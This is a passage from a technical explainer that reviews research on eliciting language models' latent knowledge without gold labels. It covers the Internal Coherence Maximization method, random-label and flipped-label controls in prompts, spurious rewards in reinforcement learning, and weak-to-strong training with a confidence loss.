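6. Lower the temperature T and return to step 2.

The temperature at step n is 10 / (1 + 0.99 log n). A change that lowers the score by 5 therefore has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step, 6% at step 100 and 2% at step 1,000.

In the published formula, a new label's own term is the logarithm of a probability, which is at most zero, so it can never raise the score. To raise the score, the label has to make the earlier ones more predictable or remove a contradiction. A large α magnifies any loss, which fits Wen and colleagues' observation that a large α usually produced better labels but could make the search reject too many of them.

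The search took 2.0 to 3.9 steps per example, depending on the task. Starting with no labels gave nearly random results, because the model had too little context to work out the task. Labeling every example at the start, whether at random or with the model's zero-shot answers, often trapped the search in a poor solution.

Wen and colleagues tested how much the first eight labels matter by varying them on TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B. Random labels led to about the same average accuracy as gold ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Even when all eight were wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately. Eight wrong labels are a small reversed set, so on this task the wording seems to be enough to steer the search back toward correct labels.

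The consistency rule was essential on Alpaca, a dataset of user requests with two chatbot replies each. Without the rule, the search almost always gave every comparison the same label. On TruthfulQA, removing the rule rarely had this effect, and accuracy fell only moderately. The moderate drop also suggests that the possible leak through TruthfulQA's consistency rule accounts for only part of ICM's accuracy there.

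Even a highly coherent set of labels can be wrong. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* ran a related search on GSM8K with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using 100 questions at a time. Average accuracy was 24.9% at the start and 35.6% after 40 rounds, but the average of each run's best round was 45.9%, and those rounds came about halfway through. Choosing the best round for each run exaggerates the peak somewhat, but someone without gold labels wouldn't know when to stop. The paper's main theorem concerns learning from some correct labels with coherence as an additional criterion, and the paper only conjectures that coherence alone can be enough.

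### Results against gold and human labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned base models on ICM's labels and compared them with the same models fine-tuned on other labels. On GSM8K, the models judged solutions written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped produce the gold labels by checking the solutions' intermediate steps. On Alpaca, the models judged which reply was more helpful and harmless. Another set of comparison labels came from the chat model GPT-4o, which answered each example ten times, with the majority answer used as the label.

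| | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Training examples | 2,560 | 2,560 | 2,048 |
| Test examples | 2,971 | 1,000 | 933 |
| ICM labels | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| Gold labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |
| Human labels | – | – | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o labels | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| CCS probe | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 |

The human labels for Alpaca are weak labels from real people, since only one person judged each training comparison. The test labels are majority votes of four people. ICM's lead over the human training labels is 2.5 points. With 933 test comparisons, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the lead is modest evidence that ICM is better and somewhat stronger evidence that it isn't much worse.

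ICM also outperformed GPT-4o's labels by 9 points on TruthfulQA, but GPT-4o labeled each answer separately, while ICM could use the consistency rule to compare answers to the same question. ICM's match with gold labels on TruthfulQA also depended on the model's size. With Llama 3.1 8B, ICM fell moderately short of gold labels.

Wen and colleagues write that the results at first looked too good to be true. To make sure the method had no access to gold labels, they copied the data without labels to a new file and ran the method again. One of them also replicated the findings on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku using separate code. Shrivastava and colleagues later had trouble reproducing the results on two of the datasets with the public code.

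ICM's large lead over CCS may have little to do with mutual predictability. In a comment on Wen and colleagues' forum post, a researcher described training probes on Llama 2 13B to find labels that other labels predict well, which worked almost as well as using gold labels. But when Shrivastava and colleagues compared a probe of this kind with CCS on the same datasets, the two performed about equally well. They suggest both methods favor directions that separate the examples by a wide margin. The commenter, who had mentored follow-up experiments on ICM, later became more skeptical that mutual predictability explained its success.

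### Guessing the gender of blog authors

The most direct comparison with weak labels uses a task that people find hard. The model reads two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and judges which is more likely to be the man's. The posts come from a research collection of blogs whose writers had stated their gender. Wen and colleagues hired five native speakers to judge 48 pairs for use as examples in a prompt, and another 100 pairs to estimate human accuracy. The annotators were right 53.8% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second.

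The model's accuracy was 79.7% with ICM's labels and 80.5% with gold labels. Prompting with the human labels gave lower accuracy, as did prompting a chat model without examples. If we treat the annotators' 60% accuracy as the supervisor's, ICM has a PGR of 0.96.

The human labels were a very weak baseline, though, because all 48 together carry only about 0.2 bits by the earlier calculation. If the gold and ICM prompts also contained more than 48 examples, that would explain some of their lead. The experiment shows that a strong model can do the task without help from people who can do it, but it doesn't compare ICM with thousands of weak labels.

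Shrivastava and colleagues found that the model may not have needed ICM either. With Llama 3.1 70B, they measured about 75% accuracy zero-shot and about 78% with gold labels. The original experiment had reported a zero-shot accuracy of roughly 65%. They weren't sure why their results differed, but suspected the prompt format. By their figures, zero-shot prompting alone has a PGR of 0.83, and ICM would need to add only about three points to match gold labels. This strengthens the case that the accuracy comes from the model's prior rather than from ICM's search. In their tests, randomly labeled examples lowered accuracy below the zero-shot level, so the nearly random human labels may have done the same.

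### Why labels with equal accuracy differ

Wen and colleagues tested whether ICM's labels match gold ones simply because base models tolerate errors in their examples. They compared ICM's labels with sets that were equally accurate but had their errors in random places. ICM's labels always worked substantially better as examples in prompts for Llama models, so the effect of a set of labels depends on which ones are wrong as well as how many.

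A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the model's own rule for a task is right 80% of the time, and ICM labels every example by that rule. The labels are then 80% accurate, and the rule fits all of them. If another set of labels is also 80% accurate but has random errors, the rule fits only 68% of those labels (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). This makes it much harder for the model to tell from the examples that its rule is the one to use. ICM's errors don't add this difficulty, because the model would have made the same errors anyway.

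The correct rule fits 80% of the labels in the other set, more than the model's own rule does. A short prompt has too few examples for this to help, but a model with enough of them could learn to do better than 80%. It could not learn to do so from ICM's labels, because they contain no evidence against its own rule.

This may also explain an apparent conflict with Burns and colleagues' experiment on SciQ, where random errors did less harm than the supervisors' errors. The supervisors' errors followed rules that the students could learn. ICM's errors follow the student's own rule, so the student has no new rule to learn from them. Systematic errors can therefore be better than random ones when they come from the student itself, although they are worse when they come from another source.

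This affects the inference from equal accuracy because it shows that labels can improve a model's performance without giving it new information about the answers. Apart from random choices, ICM's labels come entirely from the base model, the unlabeled examples, the prompt and the consistency rule. Randomly perturbed gold labels worked less well, even though they contain outside information. At least in prompts like these, labels seem to work mainly by making clear which of the model's own rules to apply.

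Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, repeated the test on a larger scale. They used ICM to predict the views of various groups, with six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families and four datasets. For comparison, they randomly changed ICM's labels so that accuracy stayed within half a point but the labels became less predictable from one another. The changed labels did worse in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. The size of the effect is less certain, because Mahbub and colleagues describe a gain of about eight points for Llama 3.1 70B on questions about national opinion, but their detailed results show 71.7% against 67.0%, a gain of 4.7 points.

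### An assistant trained without preference labels

The most ambitious test was to train a chat assistant from the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2025 model. Wen and colleagues took 5,000 pairs of replies and described the task in a sentence about which reply was more helpful, harmless and honest. They used labels from their method to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to write replies that score highly. They trained a second assistant the same way, except that its reward model learned from human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in production.

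The replies were too long to fit thousands of them into one prompt, so the researchers used a different version of ICM:

1. The base model labels every example zero-shot.
2. The researchers divide the examples into several groups.
3. For each group, they fine-tune a copy of the model on all the other groups, and the copy relabels the group it hasn't seen.
4. Where labels contradict each other, the most confident one decides the rest.
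5. They merge the new labels, fine-tune the model on them and repeat the process.

This version still makes labels predictable from one another, but it has no overall score, temperature or random starting labels. It is closer to bootstrapping, so the assistant provides evidence that a model can learn from its own labels, but little about the original search.

Claude 4 Opus's production reward model graded the two assistants. They scored about the same on average, and the one trained without human labels learned faster. It did better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding.

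The reward models show a similar weakness. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the one trained on 5,000 of the model's own labels beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6%. But a reward model trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average. It scored 66% on two especially difficult parts of the test, one of them in math, where most of the other reward models were close to guessing. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what the base model can already do.

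*Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post on Anthropic's blog by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, had first reported a better result with older models. Their reward model, based on Claude 3 Haiku, scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for the human-supervised one. The Claude 3.5 Haiku assistant trained with it won 60% of comparisons with its human-supervised counterpart. The released version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training, won 92%.

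In the revised experiments, a reward model based on Claude 3.5 Haiku still did slightly better with its own labels than with 5,000 human ones. Sonnet's own labels were better than Haiku's, raising accuracy on RewardBench from 69% to 79%, but Sonnet gained even more from the human labels. If pretraining replaced labels as models improved, the stronger model should have benefited less from the human labels. But these were careful production labels, and weak ones might not have helped as much.

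### Contamination and remaining human input

ICM might also do well because the base models had seen the answers in pretraining. Wen and colleagues couldn't search Llama's pretraining data, but they give several reasons to doubt this. The Llama models' zero-shot accuracy was only 60% on TruthfulQA, 50% on Alpaca and 48% on GSM8K. They had also turned GSM8K and TruthfulQA into yes-or-no tasks, which differ from the published versions. Other work had found signs of serious contamination in Qwen models but not in Llama. And the data for the Claude assistant wasn't in Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining text.

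The last point is the strongest. Low zero-shot accuracy is weak evidence against memorization, because a bad prompt can hide memorized answers as easily as it hides an ability. Changing the format doesn't help much either, since a model that remembers the answer to a math problem can use it to judge a proposed solution. Contamination would also help the model trained on gold labels, so the comparison could still be fair, but a match would then show only that the model remembers the answers.

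ICM also still depends on people to choose the examples and write the prompt and the consistency rule. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that ICM gives limited control over the model's behavior and so doesn't remove the need for a task description or a constitution (a written set of principles for the model). Someone also has to check that the model interprets the principles as intended. As the poem experiment showed, ICM can't find a preference unless the prompt or the model's usual idea of quality suggests it.

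### Moral judgments and public opinion

Moral judgments are a natural next test, because people disagree about them and good labels are hard to get. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B. On 2,024 everyday judgments from the Norm Bank collection, ICM's labels agreed with the human labels at least 81% of the time for every model. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels for three of the four models.

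They also tested ICM on ETHICS, a set of short scenarios, using 1,024 examples for each of four kinds of moral reasoning. Accuracy on commonsense morality rose from 65% zero-shot to 86% with ICM for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 67% to 96% for Mistral 7B. The utilitarian examples, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant, were much harder. Accuracy on these rose from 52% to 60% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 49% to 60% for Mistral 7B, and from 76% to 82% for Llama 3.1 70B. On most parts of ETHICS, fine-tuning on ICM's labels matched fine-tuning on human labels.

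This comparison is less clean than the original one. Alizadeh and colleagues describe the human-label baseline as a fine-tuned chat model, while the models trained on ICM's labels were base models, so the match could reflect the different starting models as well as the labels. Both datasets were also public before these models were trained, so contamination is possible.

A third test covered 8,094 statements that a certain group of people has, or should have, a certain human right. Base models made errors on 12.0% of them, chat models on 9.9%, and ICM on 4.1%. Alizadeh and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in social bias. But the test measures how consistently a model affirms these rights, so the right answer is always "true". ICM typically fails by giving every example the same label, and if that label were "true", this failure would earn a perfect score. The result is therefore poor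 evidence that ICM brought out a moral concept.

Mahbub and colleagues tested whether ICM can represent different groups' opinions, including those of 13 countries and of US Democrats, Republicans and independents. The prompt named the group, and the base model labeled survey answers according to what most of the group's members would say. An instruction-tuned version of the same model then used these labels as examples for new questions. With Llama 3.1 70B, ICM was 71.7% accurate on the countries and 81.9% on the US groups, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% for gold labels. Naming the group makes it much clearer whose judgment the model should predict, as long as its training data included enough about the group's members.

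Smaller models did less well. For the countries, they recovered roughly half to two thirds of the improvement that gold labels gave over zero-shot prompting. With OLMo 3 7B, ICM's examples did worse than zero-shot prompting on three of the four datasets. Even with Llama 3.1 70B, ICM gave no significant improvement for Nigeria or Russia.

Mahbub and colleagues took the three countries with the lowest accuracy, added four correct labels for each on the questions where ICM was least certain, and ran the search again. Accuracy for Nigeria reached 70%, compared with 42% when the four questions were chosen at random. Some improvement was likely anyway, because they picked the countries where ICM did worst and used only one random seed. The added labels were the true survey results, so the experiment doesn't show whether four labels from an unreliable supervisor would have helped.

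## Random labels and simpler procedures as controls

ICM starts by randomly labeling eight examples. Even random labels in a prompt can help a model, so some of ICM's accuracy may come from this step rather than from the search that follows.

A label chosen by coin flip carries no information about its example. If a prompt with random labels still beats a zero-shot prompt, the gain must come from other things the examples show, such as what the inputs look like and which words count as answers. Suppose a model scores 60% zero-shot, 72% with randomly labeled examples and 75% with gold-labeled ones. Random labels recover 12 of the 15 points gained with gold labels, or 80%. The information in the gold labels accounts for at most the other three points, and perhaps less, because random labels can also mislead the model.

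### Random labels in prompts

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, made this comparison on 26 datasets with six language models, ranging in size from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion). Most prompts had 16 examples. For nearly all the models, replacing gold labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points. In most tests, prompts with only wrong labels kept most of the gain over zero-shot, although GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification.

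Other changes to the examples lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from unrelated text usually lowered it by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the answer words with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text, as usual. Prompts whose examples had only inputs or only labels did about as badly as zero-shot prompts, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that the models had learned which inputs go with which labels in pretraining, and that the examples mostly helped them recover that knowledge.

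These averages hid large differences between tasks. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, varied the share of correct labels on 17 datasets and found that each additional percentage point raised accuracy by about 0.31 points on average. At that rate, going from all correct labels to half correct ones lowers accuracy by about 15 points. The effect ranged from slightly below zero to 0.8 points, with the highest value on a hate speech dataset. Where correct labels made little difference, the models also performed close to chance. A random-label control can therefore mislead, because random and correct labels will also give equal scores if the model can't do the task with either.

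Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probabilities that Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models gave to the right answers. Wherever gold labels worked better than guessing, random labels almost always lowered these probabilities. Accuracy often changed less, since a model can become less sure of an answer without changing it. Random labels did more harm with more examples and in larger models. This may explain why Min and colleagues, who used 16 examples and only one model with more than 20 billion parameters, saw so little harm.

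Kossen and colleagues also tested a task that no model could have learned in pretraining, which was to identify who wrote each message in a private exchange between two of the researchers. All the Llama 2 models beat chance, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. The models could have picked up a general sense of writing style in pretraining, but they could learn which style belonged to which person only from the labels. So a model can learn something new from labels in its prompt when its prior doesn't contain the answer.

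### Flipped labels

A model that does well with random labels may still use labels. No simple rule fits random labels, so they give the model no alternative to the rule it already has. Flipped labels do give it an alternative, because if every favorable review in the prompt is labeled "negative" and every unfavorable one "positive", the reverse of the usual rule fits all the examples.

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), a study by Google researchers, used 16 examples per class with flipped labels and scored the models against the correct labels. A model that followed the flipped labels would score well below 50%. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the flipped answer more than three quarters of the time. The accuracy of Google's base model PaLM fell as low as 31%. The accuracy of smaller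 models, and of the versions of PaLM trained to follow instructions, changed little or fell only to about 50%. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored some of the instruction-trained models' lost ability to follow flipped labels.

Kossen and colleagues disagree that large models can override their priors. Their models also learned to predict flipped labels better than chance, but stayed less certain of them than of normal labels, even with the longest prompts they could use. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped only at first. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as overriding, since the Google researchers required accuracy below 50%, while Kossen and colleagues required the influence of pretraining to disappear. By either definition, enough consistent labels can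 change most of a large model's answers, though some of the prior's influence remains.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models can't learn the flipped rule at all. On two sentiment datasets, about 52% of the models' answers matched the flipped labels, which is close to guessing. With only two possible labels, no answer can match both the flipped label and the true one, so the paper's emphasis on finding no such answers doesn't support its claim.

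Larger models have better priors, but they also more readily follow labels that contradict those priors, so a strong student's size doesn't guarantee that its answers come from its prior. Weak labels usually conflict less with the prior than flipped labels do, because labels that are 75% accurate still favor the right rule over its opposite. But if the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern, a larger student may learn that pattern better.

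### Taking ICM apart

Shrivastava and colleagues applied the random-label control to ICM. They identified five possible explanations for its accuracy: the randomly labeled examples, bootstrapping, labeling the easy examples first, the consistency rules, and mutual predictability. They then built simple procedures from the first four and compared them with gold labels on the original datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B for the other datasets.

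The most successful procedure combined bootstrapping with consistency:

1. Have the model label a set of training examples zero-shot.
2. Where the labels contradict each other, keep the "true" label that the model is most confident about and change the others to fit.
3. Use eight of these examples at a time in prompts to label a new set, and remove the contradictions again.
4. Put 128 of the new examples in a prompt and test the model. To fine-tune it instead, run another round with 32 examples per prompt, train on the resulting labels, and repeat with the updated model.

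The table shows how much of the gap these procedures recovered. For prompting, the gap is the difference between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many gold-labeled examples. For fine-tuning, it is the difference between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on gold labels. Each range in the table covers GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca.

| Procedure | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels in the prompt | 53–93% | 62–96% |
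| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The random-label prompts contained only two examples. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the model within a point of its accuracy with gold-labeled examples, so it apparently needed the example only to see what the task was. On GSM8K, the model's accuracy never exceeded about 61% with random labels, but reached about 68% with 16 gold labels. The model could close most of this gap using its own labels, but only after at least two rounds of bootstrapping.

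A model may not need correct labels from outside even when random labels hurt its performance. On the blog task, where random labels did so, a single round of bootstrapping from the model's own predictions matched gold labels in the prompt, so the random labels had obscured an ability the model already had.

Once the researchers removed the contradictions, fine-tuning on zero-shot labels without bootstrapping nearly matched fine-tuning on gold labels on Alpaca and GSM8K. ICM's compute-intensive search therefore seems unnecessary on these datasets. Mutual predictability might still matter, since a model that chooses each label based on earlier ones tends to make the labels easier to predict from one another.

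The comparison with ICM is less certain. Shrivastava and colleagues used the ICM scores that Wen and colleagues published, which came from prompts with the stray trailing space. The simpler procedures used corrected prompts, which gives them an advantage of unknown size.

Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't remove this advantage because they failed to reproduce ICM's results with the public code. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were the same. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. On the blog task, it reached about 65% and drifted down to about 60%. Stopping at the peak would require gold labels. Other researchers told them of similar problems, although two later teams got good results from ICM on moral judgments and survey answers.

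ICM is also slow because it rechecks every existing label whenever it considers a new one. Labeling 256 examples with Llama 3.1 70B took hours on four H200 chips, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Canavan and colleagues later studied bootstrapping instead of ICM, saying it was similarly accurate and needed much less compute.

The leak in TruthfulQA's consistency rule also affects the simpler procedures, and it can help ICM in a second way. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the rule gives London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg the same label. They can't all be the biggest, so a model may give four "true" labels a low probability even without any information about the cities. ICM would then favor four "false" labels, which match the gold labels.

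### What happens with more training data

These results come from training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000 examples on GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on gold labels gained about 10 points, while the label-free procedures mostly gained nothing. Some fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

The collapse happened when the model kept producing new labels during training. Generating all the labels once and then training on them prevented the collapse, but bootstrapping and random-label prompts still did no better with the extra examples. Examples the model labels itself give it little information about where its own rule is wrong.

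Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger training runs taught the model something new instead of only eliciting what it already knew. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. One way to test it would be to measure excess description length as the number of examples grows. Some of what the model learned may also be specific to the dataset, such as the tastes of the people who compared Alpaca's replies. In either case, the information came from the gold labels.

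Shrivastava and colleagues write that matching fewer than 3,000 gold labels "is not a very high bar". The experiment doesn't show whether 30,000 weak labels would also have helped. If those weak labels were 75% accurate and had independent errors, they could carry up to about 5,700 bits, which is more than 2,000 gold labels can carry.

### Random rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning allows a similar control. On math problems, the usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this reward with progressively worse ones. The model they trained, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

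| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewards for wrong answers still carry some information, because Shao and colleagues chose wrong answers that the model often gave, and many of those were close to the right answer. Rewards assigned by coin flip are a cleaner control, and they produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards.

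Much of this gain seems to come from a change in how the model writes its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers included Python code, which it couldn't run. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to more than 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised accuracy by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that reinforcement learning should at least beat ordinary few-shot prompting before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

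The effect depended on the model. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models hardly improved with random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods, one that uses the model's majority answers and one that uses a single labeled problem. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on others. If a method needs few labels on Qwen, that result may therefore show more about Qwen's pretraining than about the method.

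Random rewards favor no answer over any other on average, so it is odd that they have any consistent effect. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a part of the training algorithm that limits how far each update can change a token's probability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping pushes it back if it leaves this range. For a token at 0.85, the range is 0.68 to 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, this token can leave its range only at the bottom, so clipping only pushes it up, and training strengthens whatever the model was already likely to write.

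### Remembered answers

Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards mostly strengthened memorized answers in Qwen. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer 53.6% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none word for word and answered 2.0% correctly.

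They then generated arithmetic problems of 5 or 10 steps that no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Training steadily improved the model with correct rewards, but was unstable and brought no reliable gain with random ones. They also found that much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 only raised the model to the score it already reached without a chat template, the standard formatting for conversations.

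This is strong evidence that MATH-500 is a poor test for Qwen. But Wu and colleagues go too far when they say the evidence rules out mathematical ability as an explanation. Long calculations with decimal answers are a different task from competition problems, and the model may not have had a better method for them that random rewards could strengthen. Wu and colleagues also had to give partial credit for nearly correct answers, so the training was slightly different.

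### Follow-ups in 2026

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards produce gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorization account, proposing that random rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the gains to the model's strength, since a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review published in October, leaves the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

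In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) offer the best evidence so far that the prior matters. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and the other after 5 billion more tokens of selected, more task-focused text. They trained both on the same answers to synthetic math problems, with the same coin-flip rewards. When the later checkpoint wrote the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. When the earlier checkpoint wrote them, the gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points. Only the starting model differed in each comparison, so the difference in gains must come from what the model had already learned.

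Another experiment replaced the math problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. After training with random rewards, one checkpoint's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never got above 23%. Neither the rewards nor the random tokens contained any mathematics, so the instruction must have prompted problem-solving behavior that training could strengthen.

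Memorized benchmark answers can't fully explain gains on synthetic problems, though the selected text may have included similar problems. But the 68.5% is the best of 32 runs, and finding the best run requires gold labels. In one run of the earlier experiment, the later checkpoint went from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the average gain over the 16 runs in that group was 4.5 points. The averages are a better guide to what random rewards can do for someone who has no gold labels.

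## What weak labels still contribute

Who labels the training data and how long the student trains on it both make a large difference to the student's accuracy, so pretraining can't account for all of it. Training on weak labels can bring a student closer to the right answers or teach it the supervisor's mistakes, and a single run often does both.

### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that when a student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy on gold labels often rose early in training, then started to fall well before the student had seen every example once. Ordinary overfitting happens when a model memorizes examples that it sees repeatedly. These students had seen each example at most once, so they must have been learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes and applying them to new questions. Yao and colleagues' mathematical model predicts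 a similar course, with early improvement followed by a plateau set by the supervisor's bias.

To estimate how much students lost by training too long, Burns and colleagues calculated how well each would have done if training had stopped at the student's best point, as judged by gold labels. On the language tasks, stopping there raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with the end of training. It was 10 points better than stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels, which is all that someone without gold labels could do. On reward modeling, the gain was about 5 points.

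Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data. They tested what happens when imitation is easy by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's label, so a student could fit the weak labels by copying one word. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. The base models and weak labels hadn't changed, so a good prior doesn't keep a student from imitating its supervisor when imitation is easy.

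The pattern of errors matters for the same reason. In the experiments that varied the pattern but held the error rate constant, students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random. When the errors were on the longest questions, students learned those errors much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. In the test with linear classifiers, Burns and colleagues also added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the students could imitate perfectly. The students were about as accurate as the original labels, so they had filtered out the added errors but kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

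Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain this mathematically for students that are linear learners, such as a probe on frozen activations. In the simplest case,

student's error = A + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

where A is the error the student would have even with gold labels, and all errors are average squares. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average error of 5 in two different situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does worse when it can represent the larger part of the supervisors' error.

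Li and Cai also prove that unlabeled data isn't always enough to determine whether a supervisor is worth learning from. They construct two cases in which the inputs, the weak labels and the trained students are identical. The right answers differ, so the student is better than its supervisor in one case and worse in the other. A small number of gold labels can be used to distinguish the two cases. The theory doesn't cover full fine-tuning, where a student's predictions don't depend on its labels in this simple way.

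Differences between the two models can also help the student. Across 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues found that students gained more on tasks where their answers differed more from the supervisor's, after adjusting for accuracy. They take this as evidence that supervisors pass on knowledge the students lack. Another possible explanation is that students more easily filter out mistakes unlike their own. Either way, the benefit may shrink as models improve, because Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

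### What weak training changes inside the student

Burns and colleagues tested whether weak labels improve a student's internal representations as well as its answers. A linear probe trained with gold labels on the base model's final activations averaged 72% accuracy on a set of language tasks. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels first, the same kind of probe, still trained with gold labels, averaged 78%. A model fine-tuned on gold labels from the start reached 82%.

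Both probes used gold labels, so the second probe's six extra points came from the fine-tuning on weak labels. Although many of those labels were wrong, the fine-tuning made the right answers easier to read from the activations. The second probe also did noticeably better than the weakly trained student. The student therefore represented more of the right answers than it gave, presumably because its output had also picked up the supervisor's mistakes.

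It isn't clear how much of this improvement required the labels. Burns and colleagues don't report a control that fine-tunes the model on the same questions with random labels, or with the model's own labels. Training on the text of a task may be enough to make the task more salient. In their reward modeling experiments, they first trained the base model to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without people's preferences. Training on weak labels then recovered 10 to 20 percentage points more of the gap than without this step, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training.

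### Letting the student overrule its supervisor

The confidence loss, which had outperformed prompting with weak labels, works by replacing each weak label with a mixture:

L = CE(f(x), (1 − α)·f_w(x) + α·f̂(x))

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the target a low probability. The student's probability of "yes" is f(x), the weak label is f_w(x), and f̂(x) is the student's prediction converted to 1 or 0. The weight α sets how much the student's prediction counts.

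Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student predicts "yes". The target is 0.65 when α is 0.5 and 0.825 when α is 0.75, so training favors "yes" in both cases. If the supervisor instead gives "yes" a probability of 0, the targets are 0.5 and 0.75. Training then favors the student's answer only if α is above 0.5.

Burns and colleagues raised α, the weight on the student's own predictions, from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others over the first fifth of training. At the start, the student learns only from the weak labels, which show it what the task is. Its own predictions count for more later, when it would otherwise start learning the supervisor's mistakes.

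With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The weak labels hadn't changed, so plain fine-tuning must have left much of the student's prior unused. In a few settings, the student's answers matched the gold labels more often than the weak labels it had trained on. But the loss made smaller students slightly worse, and it did little for students that could copy the supervisor's answer from the prompt, whose average PGR was 0.046, with a margin of 0.108.

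In 2024 EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with public models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. The confidence loss beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of them, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is consistent with the earlier result, since Burns and colleagues also found that the confidence loss had little effect at roughly this size.

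EleutherAI also tried self-training, in which the trained student relabeled its own training data and a fresh copy of Llama 3 8B trained on the new labels. The new labels were more accurate than the supervisor's, but two rounds brought no consistent improvement. Relying more on the prior didn't help without new information. EleutherAI adds that after many rounds, the student might settle on whatever rule is most salient to it, even one unrelated to the task.

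EleutherAI concluded from this and other failed modifications that plain training on weak labels may already bring out nearly everything the model knows about these tasks. The failure of a few methods is weak evidence for such a limit, especially since the confidence loss had helped larger students much more.

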